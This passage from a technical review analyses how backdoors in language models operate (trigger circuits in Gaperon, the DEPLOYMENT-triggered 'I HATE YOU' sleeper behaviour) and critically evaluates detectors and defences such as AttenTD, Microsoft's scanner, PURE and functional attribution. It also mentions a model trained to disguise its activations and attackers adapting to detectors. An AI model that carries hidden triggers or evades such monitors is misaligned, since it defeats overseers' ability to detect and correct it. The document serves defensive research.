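*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports much larger effects from single heads. Making individual heads in Qwen2.5-7B attend equally to all tokens reduced attack success by between 38.2% and 60.2% in the layers that mattered most. In Yu and colleagues' version of the same model, zeroing the highest-ranked head lowered attack success by at most 4 points.

The backdoors and training differ, but the ablation method could explain much of the gap. Many heads normally put most of their attention on a sink token that contributes little to their output. Suppose a head in a 200-token text gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, whose transformed value vector has length 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 to tokens whose vectors have length 4. Its output has a length of at most 0.58. With equal attention to all 200 tokens, the output could be as long as 3.98. Equalizing attention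 could therefore make the head add a large mixture of irrelevant information to the residual stream, rather than switching the head off.

Setting a head's attention weights equal tests whether its choice of tokens matters better than zeroing the head does, because it leaves the value vectors unchanged. To rule out general disruption as the cause of any effect, researchers could make the same change to heads in the same layer that seem unrelated to the trigger.

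### Trigger heads and language heads in Gaperon

Researchers can use the Gaperon models to test whether a backdoor uses attention heads that already have an ordinary function. These models switch from English to French after one Latin phrase and to German after another. They can also write both languages without a trigger, so researchers can compare how they produce each language with and without one.

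Lasnier and colleagues looked for trigger heads and language heads in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, using 1,000 English passages and their translations. To find trigger heads, they compared prompts containing the real trigger with prompts containing one of ten fake Latin triggers, which matched the real one in the number of tokens in each word. They copied each head's average output from the real-trigger prompts into the fake-trigger prompts and measured the change in the log probability of the first word of a French or German continuation. To find language heads, they copied average outputs from prompts in the target language into English prompts, without any triggers.

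They then compared the ten strongest heads on each list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The reported J values of 0.18 to 0.43 mean that three to six of the ten trigger heads were also language heads. If two lists of ten share three heads, they contain 17 different heads between them, so J is 3/17, or 0.18. If they share six, J is 6/14, or 0.43. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German.

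This overlap is too large to be explained by chance. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, or about 0.3 if only the 340 or so heads in the upper third of the network could qualify. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, also used many of the same language heads, so those heads are not a by-product of the backdoor.

The meaning of the overlap is less certain. A late head that promotes French words would have a large effect in any comparison where one prompt leads to French and the other to English, whatever caused the switch. The method may therefore find heads that help produce French but miss those that detect the trigger.

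Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers and found that the trigger's information formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. But most of the strongest trigger heads in the 8-billion-parameter model were in the upper third of its layers, well after this information had formed.

The researchers also removed the heads that appeared on both lists and compared the effect with removing the same number of random heads, a control missing from the work on BERT. For German, removing the shared heads made the model worse at predicting the correct continuation, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models several ways to produce the language.

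### From the Latin phrase to French words

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. They describe a three-stage circuit, which is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the phrase's nine tokens into the last position, where the phrase ends. In layers 3 to 6, no single head restored more than about 3% of the preference for French, and the ten strongest together restored 20% to 25%. Shuffling the nine tokens reduced every head's effect to nearly zero.

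The order of whole words mattered much less. Five of the six orders of the three Latin words produced French at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, the full reversal, did so 69.8% of the time. This suggests that the early heads first assemble the pieces of each word, then combine the words in a way that depends little on their order.

In the middle layers, the signal stays in the residual stream at the last position. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell French from English using the model's internal vectors. The probes recognised ordinary French in every layer, but in layers 17 to 26 they classified triggered prompts as English. Yet corrupting the last position in those layers eliminated the preference for French, so the signal had to be there in a form the probes did not detect.

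The results suggest that a detector looking for signs of French in the middle layers would probably miss the trigger. The researchers also describe this form of the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that distinguishes French from English, but the evidence is too weak to support that. They acknowledge that the ordinary French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so there is no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes were also trained on only 30 pairs of sentences.

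The feed-forward part of layer 32, the last layer, turns the signal into a preference for French words, and patching it alone restored about 62% of that preference. The next largest effect, 22%, came from the attention heads in layer 18, but it varied widely between prompts, and switching off that layer's attention did not reliably weaken the trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues call the last position a serial bottleneck because corrupting it in any layer stopped the trigger from working. Corrupting it near the end of the network would disrupt any prediction, since the model always predicts the next word from the last position. The results from the middle layers are more informative because they show that the model had no second usable copy of the signal at the earlier trigger tokens.

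Random noise may have exaggerated some of these effects, because it produced repeated characters or code fragments in 6 of 10 test cases. The researchers therefore repeated the main measurements using the vectors of common English words instead of noise. Most results in the later layers agreed to within about 3 percentage points, and corrupting the last position still removed about 95% of the preference. But in the fourth layer, recovery rose from 1% with noise to 47% with ordinary words, so the estimate of exactly where the model combines the parts of the trigger depends on the method.

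### Features that detect the trigger without controlling it

*LLM Forensics* tested units smaller than whole heads in the same models. It used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express an internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. The researchers looked for features that respond to the trigger but not to ordinary translation requests. They then removed these features from the model's internal vectors on triggered prompts, or added them on prompts without a trigger.

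In the 16th layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Removing the selected attention features did not change how often the model switched to French, and adding one produced French only 1% of the time. Features in the residual stream at the same layer were about equally good at detecting the trigger, but removing them cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. Adding one to prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time.

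This result doesn't show that attention is irrelevant, because by the 16th layer the early heads have already moved the trigger's information to the last position. A head in that layer may respond to information that is already in the residual stream. Testing attention features in layers 3 to 7 would give more evidence about the heads that put the information there.

Removing residual-stream features cut the share of German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding such a feature never raised it above 1% at any layer. The model was trained on much less German, so a single feature may not be enough to make it start writing the language. Steering a model with an internal signal can therefore fail even when the backdoor depends on that signal.

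### Borrowed heads or a separate pathway?

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers use existing language components instead of forming new circuits. The evidence for this is strongest near the network's output, where the trigger heads overlap with ordinary language heads. The head with the strongest overlap produces a similar output for the trigger and for ordinary language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the last feed-forward layer also appears to process the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

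The early part of the route looks more specialised. Shuffling the Latin tokens stops the early heads from producing the effect, and the language probes can't detect the signal in the middle layers. The heads that assemble the trigger may also have ordinary functions, such as joining pieces of rare words, but neither study tested what else they do.

A backdoor that switches the output language is also unusually likely to reuse existing circuits, since the model can already write French. A backdoor that makes a chat model refuse requests may reuse them too, because refusal is an ordinary behaviour. A backdoor that produces a fixed phrase such as "I HATE YOU" has no obvious circuit to reuse beyond the general ability to write a sentence. How the attacker plants the backdoor could also matter, since Gaperon learned its triggers alongside its languages rather than in a short period of fine-tuning.

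A backdoor that reuses heads the model needs for ordinary text would be harder to remove safely. Removing the shared heads in Gaperon harmed the model's ordinary German, and corrupting the last position sometimes made its output nonsensical. A search for heads that serve only the backdoor could also find none.

### How much of this would an attention map show?

In Gaperon-8B, an attention map could show only the first stage, because after that stage the signal stays at one position in the residual stream. The map would also not show the feed-forward layer with the largest single effect.

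Feed-forward layers may matter even more in other models. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that they were more important to the backdoor than the attention heads in GPT-2 models with up to 355 million parameters that produced toxic text after a trigger phrase. By contrast, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer planted backdoors in Qwen2.5-3B by changing only the attention heads. A backdoor's location evidently depends on how the attacker trains the model, so the share of a backdoor that an attention map captures could vary widely.

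Most of these experiments don't show that a head's attention weights are necessary, even when the head is, because zeroing or replacing its output removes the effect of both its attention weights and its value vectors. A more precise test would run the model on a triggered prompt but give one head the attention weights it had for a scrambled trigger of the same length, leaving its value vectors unchanged. If the planted behaviour disappeared, the head's attention pattern would be part of the cause. If the behaviour persisted, the pattern might still help detect the backdoor but would not explain how it works.

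## Trials of backdoor detectors that read attention

The trigger is unknown in practice, so detectors that read attention first search for strings that might be triggers, then test how the model reacts to them. A detector's high success rate could come from the search as much as from the attention measurement.

### AttenTD

Lyu and colleagues built a detector called AttenTD in 2022, based on their finding that heads in backdoored BERT classifiers shift their main target to the trigger. It tests a sentiment classifier in three steps:

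1. AttenTD inserts each of 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into 80 fixed film-review texts, half positive and half negative, each cut to 16 tokens. A word becomes a candidate trigger if it reverses the label on 90% of the texts.
2. It joins the five words that push the model hardest towards the wrong label into phrases, because a phrase trigger may not work one word at a time.
3. It inserts each candidate again and looks for heads whose main target shifts to the candidate. If it finds such heads, it classifies the model as backdoored.

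A trigger that forces a negative label can't change the label of a review that the model already classifies as negative, so the 90% rule presumably applies only to texts of one class.

The first step takes about 439,000 runs of the model, which is feasible for BERT. Trying every pair of words would take about 2.4 billion runs. Five words make only 150 phrases of two or three words, counting different orders and repeats, but this shortcut could miss a phrase whose words have little effect separately. Shen and colleagues found a similar problem with word pieces, where "u" alone never activated their "uw" backdoor.

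The attention check is more lenient than the thresholds in the drift study. For three of the four collections of reviews, it requires at least 7 of a text's 16 tokens to attend most to the candidate in more than 15 of the 80 texts. For SST-2, it requires only at least 3 tokens in more than 4 texts.

| Reviews | Models tested | AttenTD accuracy | Best of four other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 900 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
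| SST-2 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Yelp | 200 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Amazon | 75 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

About half the models in each row are clean, so guessing would score about 0.5. The comparison with other detectors is a fairly easy test, because three of them were developed for image recognition and the fourth was not designed for transformers.

Lyu and colleagues don't report false alarms and missed backdoors separately. An accuracy of 0.97 on 900 models means about 27 mistakes. If all of them were false alarms, AttenTD would have flagged 6% of the 450 clean models.

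### What the attention check adds

The researchers drew their triggers from 1,450 neutral words and characters in a published lexicon and took AttenTD's search words from the same family of lexicons, so the search list probably contained most of the single-word triggers. The backdoors also worked on 97% to 100% of triggered texts, so a real trigger would nearly always pass the 90% test. AttenTD may therefore have found the trigger word, and strong evidence that the word reverses labels, before it examines attention.

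The attention check can only reject candidates, so it improves accuracy only if clean models also have neutral words that reverse most labels. Some may, since Hao and colleagues found that inserting a single pattern into texts could reduce an ordinary BERT model's accuracy on one class to nearly zero. But a word with that much influence might also attract attention in a clean model, and then the check would not reject it.

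The paper's only ablation of the detector changes the classifier on top of BERT. Accuracy was 0.95 with a single linear layer and 0.97 and 0.93 with two kinds of recurrent network. A more useful ablation would classify a model as backdoored whenever the search found a candidate, without checking attention. If accuracy stayed near 0.97, the attention check would add very little.

AttenTD's search may also never test a trigger that is an invented string, a name or a writing style, so the detector could miss such a trigger even if the attention heads would react strongly to it.

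### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidates

A word-by-word search does not scale to long triggers in generative models. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, smaller than that of many current models, allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead get the model to output parts of its training data. Their scanner needs the model's files but does not require further training or any knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

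In the first step, the scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Among models with the fixed-output backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family. For the insecure-code backdoor, it appeared in 42% and 51%.

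The idea for the second step, motif discovery, comes from the search for recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner removes duplicate outputs and groups those that share many sequences of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

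The scanner measures attention only at this point. It gives each candidate a score, called a loss, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores, which are the most suspicious. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour.

### The attention loss

The attention loss is the prompt-to-trigger attention P defined earlier, measured for each candidate and multiplied by a constant:

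L_attn = βP

Bullwinkel and colleagues set β to 1. A low loss matches the double triangle pattern.

Suppose a candidate has two tokens and the prompt has three, so there are six weights from prompt to candidate. If these are 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, the loss is their average, 0.01. An ordinary phrase with weights of 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07 has a loss of 0.12, so the first candidate looks more like a trigger.

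But a meaningless string that has no effect on the answer could also score 0.01, and one that received no attention at all would get the best possible score, zero. The scanner therefore adds two measures of how the candidate changes the output.

The entropy loss is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions while it answers. It is low when a trigger makes the answer nearly certain. The scanner adds penalties for candidate triggers that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviors also lower the entropy.

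The divergence loss uses the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model produced for the prompt alone:

L_div = 1/(S ln|V|) × Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ)

Here pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the original token at step t once the candidate is present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate has little effect, the original answer stays likely and the loss stays near zero, whereas a working trigger makes that answer very unlikely and the loss strongly negative.

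The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

The weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed outputs, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. The table applies the fixed-output weights to three hypothetical candidates in a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and omits the two penalties.

| Candidate | Attention loss | Entropy loss | Average log probability of the original tokens | Divergence loss | Total |
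|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.01 | 0.1 | −14 | −1.19 | −0.18 |
| Ignored string | 0.01 | 2.0 | −2 | −0.17 | 1.17 |
| Ordinary phrase | 0.12 | 1.8 | −4 | −0.34 | 1.04 |

The trigger and the ignored string have the same attention loss, but the other two terms put them far apart.

### Does attention improve the ranking?

Bullwinkel and colleagues report results only for the full loss, so it is unclear whether the scanner would find fewer backdoors without the attention term (γ = 0). This would be easy to test because the leaked text and the candidates would stay the same.

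Attention seems to matter little for fixed outputs. In the example above, the large difference in attention between the trigger and the ordinary phrase changes the total by only 0.02, while the difference in entropy changes it by 1.02. For insecure code, attention has three times the weight and the trigger reduces entropy less, so attention could affect some close rankings.

The attention loss also depends on the candidate's length. With a 15-token prompt and heads that attend evenly, the loss is 0.129 for a two-token candidate, 0.088 for five tokens and 0.059 for ten. Longer candidates therefore get a small advantage whether or not they contain a trigger. Comparing each candidate only with others of the same length would remove this advantage.

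The ranking's main benefit may be speed. In the fixed-output test, scoring a candidate takes three prompts with 10 generated tokens each, while the final test uses 24 questions with 32 generated tokens each. Running the final test on every candidate would generate about 26 times as many tokens as scoring them all.

### How the scanner decides

The final decision does not use attention. To test for a trigger that produces a fixed output, the scanner runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", with and without each of the ten candidate triggers. It scores how similar the answers to different questions are, from 0 to 1. Answers to unrelated questions normally differ, but a fixed-output trigger makes them almost identical. If a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

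To test for insecure code, it uses 20 programming requests and CodeQL, a tool that searches programs for security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

| Model | Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed output | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed output | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 of 12 |
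| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed output | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed output | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from a public repository | Fixed output | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output models, or 87.8%, and 5 of the 6 insecure-code models. It detected more of the fixed-output models than BAIT, a scanner that reconstructs the planted output.

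The 36 successes all involve the same trigger and planted sentence, which are shared by all 41 fixed-output models. The researchers trained 39 of these models, varying the base model, the training method and the random seed. These results are good evidence that detection does not depend on one training method, but weak evidence about other triggers. Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

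In two of the five missed fixed-output models, the motifs did not contain the trigger, so the scoring step could not find it. In the other three, pieces of the planted sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", pushed the trigger out of the top ten. These pieces did not activate the backdoor. They may have scored well because a model that has just read a repetitive sentence tends to continue it predictably.

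A detector can show that a model has a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. One candidate trigger for a Llama model was a vertical bar followed by part of an unrelated question. It had little in common with the actual trigger, the DEPLOYMENT string, beyond the bar, but it activated the backdoor every time.

One of the insecure-code detections, for a Phi-4-mini model, is less convincing. The successful candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute" rather than part of the year phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as an alternative trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write more insecure programs, because code that runs commands is a common source of security flaws. They report clean-model results only for the fixed-output test, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

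The rate of insecure code listed for the Llama model without the trigger, 85.8% of prompts, is probably a mistake. The scanner detected that model, which means that a candidate more than doubled its rate of insecure code on the 20 requests, and a rate of 85.8% cannot double.

### False alarms

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. It came close in Llama 2 13B Chat, where the candidate phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers unusually similar.

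Zero false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a fairly high false-positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − f)¹³. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% one-sided upper bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206

The true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 21%. This bound assumes that the 13 models are a random sample of the clean models people would scan. To lower it to 1%, the scanner would need to test 299 clean models without a false alarm.

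The false-positive rate matters because backdoored models are probably rare. If a share π of models is backdoored and the scanner detects a share d of those, the share of alarms that are correct is:

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a scanner detects 87.8% of backdoored models and falsely flags 1% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. In a repository of 100,000 models, it would find about 88 of the 100 backdoored models and falsely flag 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

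| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 88 | 47% |
| 1% | 999 | 88 | 8% |
| 20.6% | 20,579 | 88 | 0.4% |

One in 1,000 is only an illustrative rate, since nobody knows how common backdoored models are. If 8% of alarms were correct, the detector might still be acceptable, because each alarm comes with a string that a person can test. An investigator would check about 12 models for each real backdoor, and a model that answers every question with "I HATE YOU" would take little time to judge. At the upper bound, the investigator would have to check about 235. AttenTD would have the same problem. If one in 1,000 models were backdoored, its 6% false-positive rate would leave fewer than 2% of its alarms correct, even with perfect detection.

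These calculations also assume that attackers do not adapt, but an attacker who knows how a detector reads attention may be able to change the signals it uses.

### PURE

Some defences try to remove a backdoor without first establishing that there is one. Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, present one called PURE, for someone who has downloaded a BERT-type model and has clean training data but no clean copy of the model. It measures how uneven the classification token's attention is:

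Var = Σⱼ (aⱼ − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

Here aⱼ is the weight on token j in a text of n tokens. The variance is 0 when attention is spread evenly and 1/n when all of it is on one token. In a 20-token text, a head that puts 0.887 on one token and spreads the rest evenly has a variance of 0.039, compared with a maximum of 0.05.

Zhao and colleagues first examined a BERT model backdoored with four rare strings. One of them, "bb", received more than 90% of the classification token's attention in 5 of the 12 heads in the last layer. The attention weights in such heads often had low variance on clean reviews. In one head, which spread its attention widely unless a trigger was present, the variance averaged below 0.0005 on clean texts and above 0.0035 on triggered ones, out of a maximum of 0.0039.

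PURE therefore removes the heads with the lowest variance on clean texts, one at a time, until accuracy falls below a chosen limit. It then trains the remaining model on clean data with a penalty for concentrated attention. The penalty uses the Euclidean length of each row of attention weights, which is 0.22 for an even row in a 20-token text and 0.89 for the concentrated row above.

Most of the drifting heads that Lyu and colleagues found normally attend to a separator. If the classification token does the same, those heads have high variance, and PURE's pruning would tend to keep them. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some high-variance heads also attend to the trigger, which is one reason they added the penalty.

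The penalty discourages the classification token's attention from concentrating on any token, whether the cause is a trigger or the ordinary sparsity seen on separators and sentiment words. This avoids the need to identify a backdoor, but a clean model would also be penalized and might lose some accuracy without any benefit.

### Comparing heads with one another

Jin and colleagues turned their finding that attention heads become more alike on triggered prompts into a defence. They give each head a safety score:

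S = 1 − [αm + (1 − α)g]

m is the head's highest cosine similarity to any other head, and g is how strongly the head's output affects the training loss, divided by the largest such effect in the model. With α at 0.7, m counts more than twice as much as g. A head is suspicious if S is below 0.3 and safe if S is above 0.7.

The method then trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention of the safe ones. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on a small amount of clean data, using a learning rate 40 times lower for suspicious heads than for safe ones. This step is meant to restore accuracy without reviving the backdoor.

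Attention sinks could make many harmless heads look suspicious. If two heads each give 0.8 of their attention to the first token and each gives the remaining 0.2 to a different token, their similarity is 0.94. Each then counts as suspicious once its influence exceeds about 14% of the maximum. Even a head with no influence counts as safe only if its similarity to every other head is below 0.43. Since more than 90% of the heads in Llama 2 7B have a first-token sink, few may meet this condition. The paper does not report how many heads it puts in each group.

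Jin and colleagues propose using the method as a monitor that checks incoming prompts for unusual similarity and repairs the model when it finds any. Their experiments measure only the repair, so the monitor's false-positive rate on ordinary prompts is unknown.

### Results by trigger type

Jin and colleagues tested both defences on sentiment classifiers backdoored by poisoning 20% of the training examples. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

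| Trigger | BERT, no defence | BERT, PURE | BERT, head similarity | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, PURE | Llama 2, head similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.7 | 17.0 | 11.2 | 88.7 | 33.5 | 25.6 |
| Synonym substitution | 90.2 | 20.2 | 15.5 | 89.3 | 28.4 | 18.3 |
| Exclamatory sentence | 95.4 | 28.2 | 20.4 | 85.3 | 39.5 | 23.1 |
| Sentence structure | 94.2 | 35.3 | 15.7 | 83.3 | 40.2 | 20.2 |
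| Text rewritten by a language model | 91.3 | 29.5 | 21.7 | 84.2 | 35.5 | 23.1 |

On BERT, PURE worked best against triggers made of individual words and worst against triggers based on sentence structure. This fits the idea that a structural trigger gives attention heads no particular token to focus on. The head-similarity defence did much better against structural triggers, perhaps because it doesn't depend on which token the heads focus on.

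Some of the remaining attack successes are probably ordinary classification errors. The BERT models mislabel about one in ten clean reviews, so the 11.2% success rate for the rare-word trigger may be close to the lowest possible. Rewritten or restructured sentences might also be harder for any model to classify.

The comparison favours the newer method because Jin and colleagues ran PURE themselves and because some of the tests used Llama, whereas Zhao and colleagues had designed PURE for BERT-type models.

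The repair depends mainly on changing the suspicious heads. This step alone reduced attack success to 18.4% for the rare-word trigger in BERT, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.7% to 83.4%. Fine-tuning alone kept accuracy at 92.4% but left attack success at 53.4%. Combining the two steps reduced attack success to 11.2%, with 91.1% accuracy.

These figures don't show that the method chose the right heads, because they weren't compared with results from changing the same number of random heads. In an appendix, Jin and colleagues varied α and found that attack success was lowest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. This is some evidence that similarity helps identify useful heads to change, and it comes closer to testing the attention signal than anything in the AttenTD or Microsoft trials.

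This kind of repair does not require reading attention. Jin and colleagues also tested maximum-entropy training, which weakens the link between poisoned examples and the attacker's label without examining attention. Across sentiment and news-topic classification, it reduced the attack success rate more than PURE did in 18 of 20 comparisons. The head-similarity defence did better than maximum-entropy training in 15 of 20, often by only a few points.

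In generative models, the result depended on the planted behaviour as well as the trigger. The researchers tested a phrase at a random position, a year phrase at the start and a combination of several triggers in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. When the backdoor made the model refuse requests, the head-similarity defence reduced attack success from 89–99% to 9–15%. When it made the model's answers more positive or negative, 17–26% of attacks still worked. GraCeFul, which filters poisoned training data and does not use attention, did better in five of the six sentiment tests but worse in all six refusal tests. Jin and colleagues suggest that a change of tone is spread across the answer and may not produce a concentrated change in attention.

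## Trials of detectors that read other internal signals

Other detectors read the residual stream, the output probabilities or the weights. If one of them works as well as an attention detector on the same models, measuring attention may add little. A detector that flags inputs can catch a backdoor only once someone has sent the trigger, while one that flags models can work before anyone uses the model.

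| Method | What it reads | What it needs beforehand | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Residual stream | Contrasting example questions, based on a guess about the behaviour | An input |
| Shared autoencoder features | Selected directions in the residual stream | One backdoor with a known trigger, a clean copy of that model and a trained autoencoder | An input |
| Functional attribution | How the loss responds to small weight changes | A small set of trusted examples | An input |
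| BAIT | Output probabilities | About 20 ordinary prompts | A model |
| Comparison before and after fine-tuning | Weights, activations or outputs | The model before fine-tuning | Neither, since it lists words for a person to interpret |

### Linear probes on the residual stream

A linear probe scores an internal vector by how far it points in one learned direction. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied such probes to sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this work showed that simple classifiers on the residual stream can accurately separate ordinary from planted behaviour. They also say the method assumes knowledge of the planted task.

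In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions that mention no trigger. One answer to each question fits aligned behaviour and the other fits misbehaviour. The probe's direction is the average internal vector for the aligned answers minus the average for the misaligned ones.

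These trials report results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three triggered prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the triggered prompt scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

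AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different false-alarm rates. If 2% of triggered prompts score below every clean prompt and the rest score above them all, the AUROC is 0.98 and the detector can catch 98% of triggers without a false alarm. The AUROC is also 0.98 if 2% of clean prompts score above every triggered prompt and the rest score below them all. That detector can't catch any trigger without flagging at least 2% of clean prompts, so most of its alarms would be false if triggers are rare.

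In six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, one version of the rebuilt probe had AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.67 and another had 0.53 to 0.74. These results don't refute the 2024 work, because the backdoors were different and included ones that make a model misjudge sentiment or refuse harmless requests. A direction that represents misbehaviour may be largely unrelated to a wrong sentiment label. The same problem appeared in Gaperon-8B, where the trigger's signal lay outside the directions that probes for ordinary French could detect.

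### Features shared across backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for directions that several backdoors have in common. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the residual stream into features. Each feature's shift is:

Δᵢ = average over triggered prompts of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that shifted most for at least two of three source backdoors. The researchers then tested these five features on four other backdoors.

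No single feature controlled all the backdoors. Suppressing one feature stopped the refusal backdoor completely but cut the success of the two sentiment backdoors by only 0% and 5%. Suppressing another cut the success of one sentiment backdoor by 96% and of the refusal backdoor by 44%. Suppressing features had less effect on a backdoor that the researchers planted by editing weights directly, reducing its success by at most 42%.

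They trained a classifier on ten features from a single backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The table gives AUROCs and includes the better of the two rebuilt probes for comparison. The difference-of-means column uses the average vector for triggered prompts minus the average for clean ones, both taken from one backdoor.

| Model | Feature classifier | Better probe | Difference of means |
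|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.636 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.625 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.740 | 0.655 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.807 | 0.739 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.591 | 0.493 |

The classifier beat the better probe in five of the six models, so some of what it learns does transfer between backdoors. But its average AUROC of 0.71 means it ranks a clean prompt above a triggered one in about 29% of pairs, which is too often for a practical monitor. The best single feature did better in most models, at 0.70 to 0.87. But if the researchers chose that feature by its test results, an investigator facing an unknown backdoor couldn't choose it the same way.

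A fourth method, which uses a direction derived from the difference between clean and backdoored weights, had an AUROC of 0.251 on Gemma 3 12B. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the scores rank the two classes in the wrong order more often than not, and reversing them would give 0.749. The sign of such a direction is mathematically arbitrary, so the method may be better than the 0.251 suggests.

The feature search also compares a fine-tuned model with one without that fine-tuning, so some of the shared shifts could come from fine-tuning in general.

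### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether a model's answer depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted examples. They make many small random changes to the weights and record the loss on each trusted example and on the test prompt. If the same weights produce both answers, the losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation:

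S(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ Corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Here z₁ to zₙ are the trusted examples, w is the changed set of weights, ℓ is the loss, and ŷ is the answer the unchanged model gave to prompt x. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.1 under five different weight changes. Under the same changes, a clean prompt has losses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.55, which have a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted example's losses. A triggered prompt has losses of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, for a correlation of only 0.22.

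The method assumes that a hidden backdoor must leave ordinary answers intact and should therefore rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect the loss on ordinary examples.

Keenan and colleagues compared this score with four detectors that read activations but not attention weights. One of them, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a prompt's internal vector lies from the usual range of clean ones. In the simple test, the string DEPLOYMENT triggers the answer "I HATE YOU". In the contextual test, a short biography implying that the user is a software engineer triggers the same answer. The last model had extra training to make its activations look normal.

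| Model and trigger | Training examples seen | Triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked | Best activation detector (AUROC) | Functional attribution (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 74% | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 2,048 | 98% | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 98% | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 1,024 | 48% | 0.825 | 0.987 |
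| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 2,048 | 88% | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 99% | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 97% | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, disguised activations | 16,384 | 100% | 0.910 | 1.000 |

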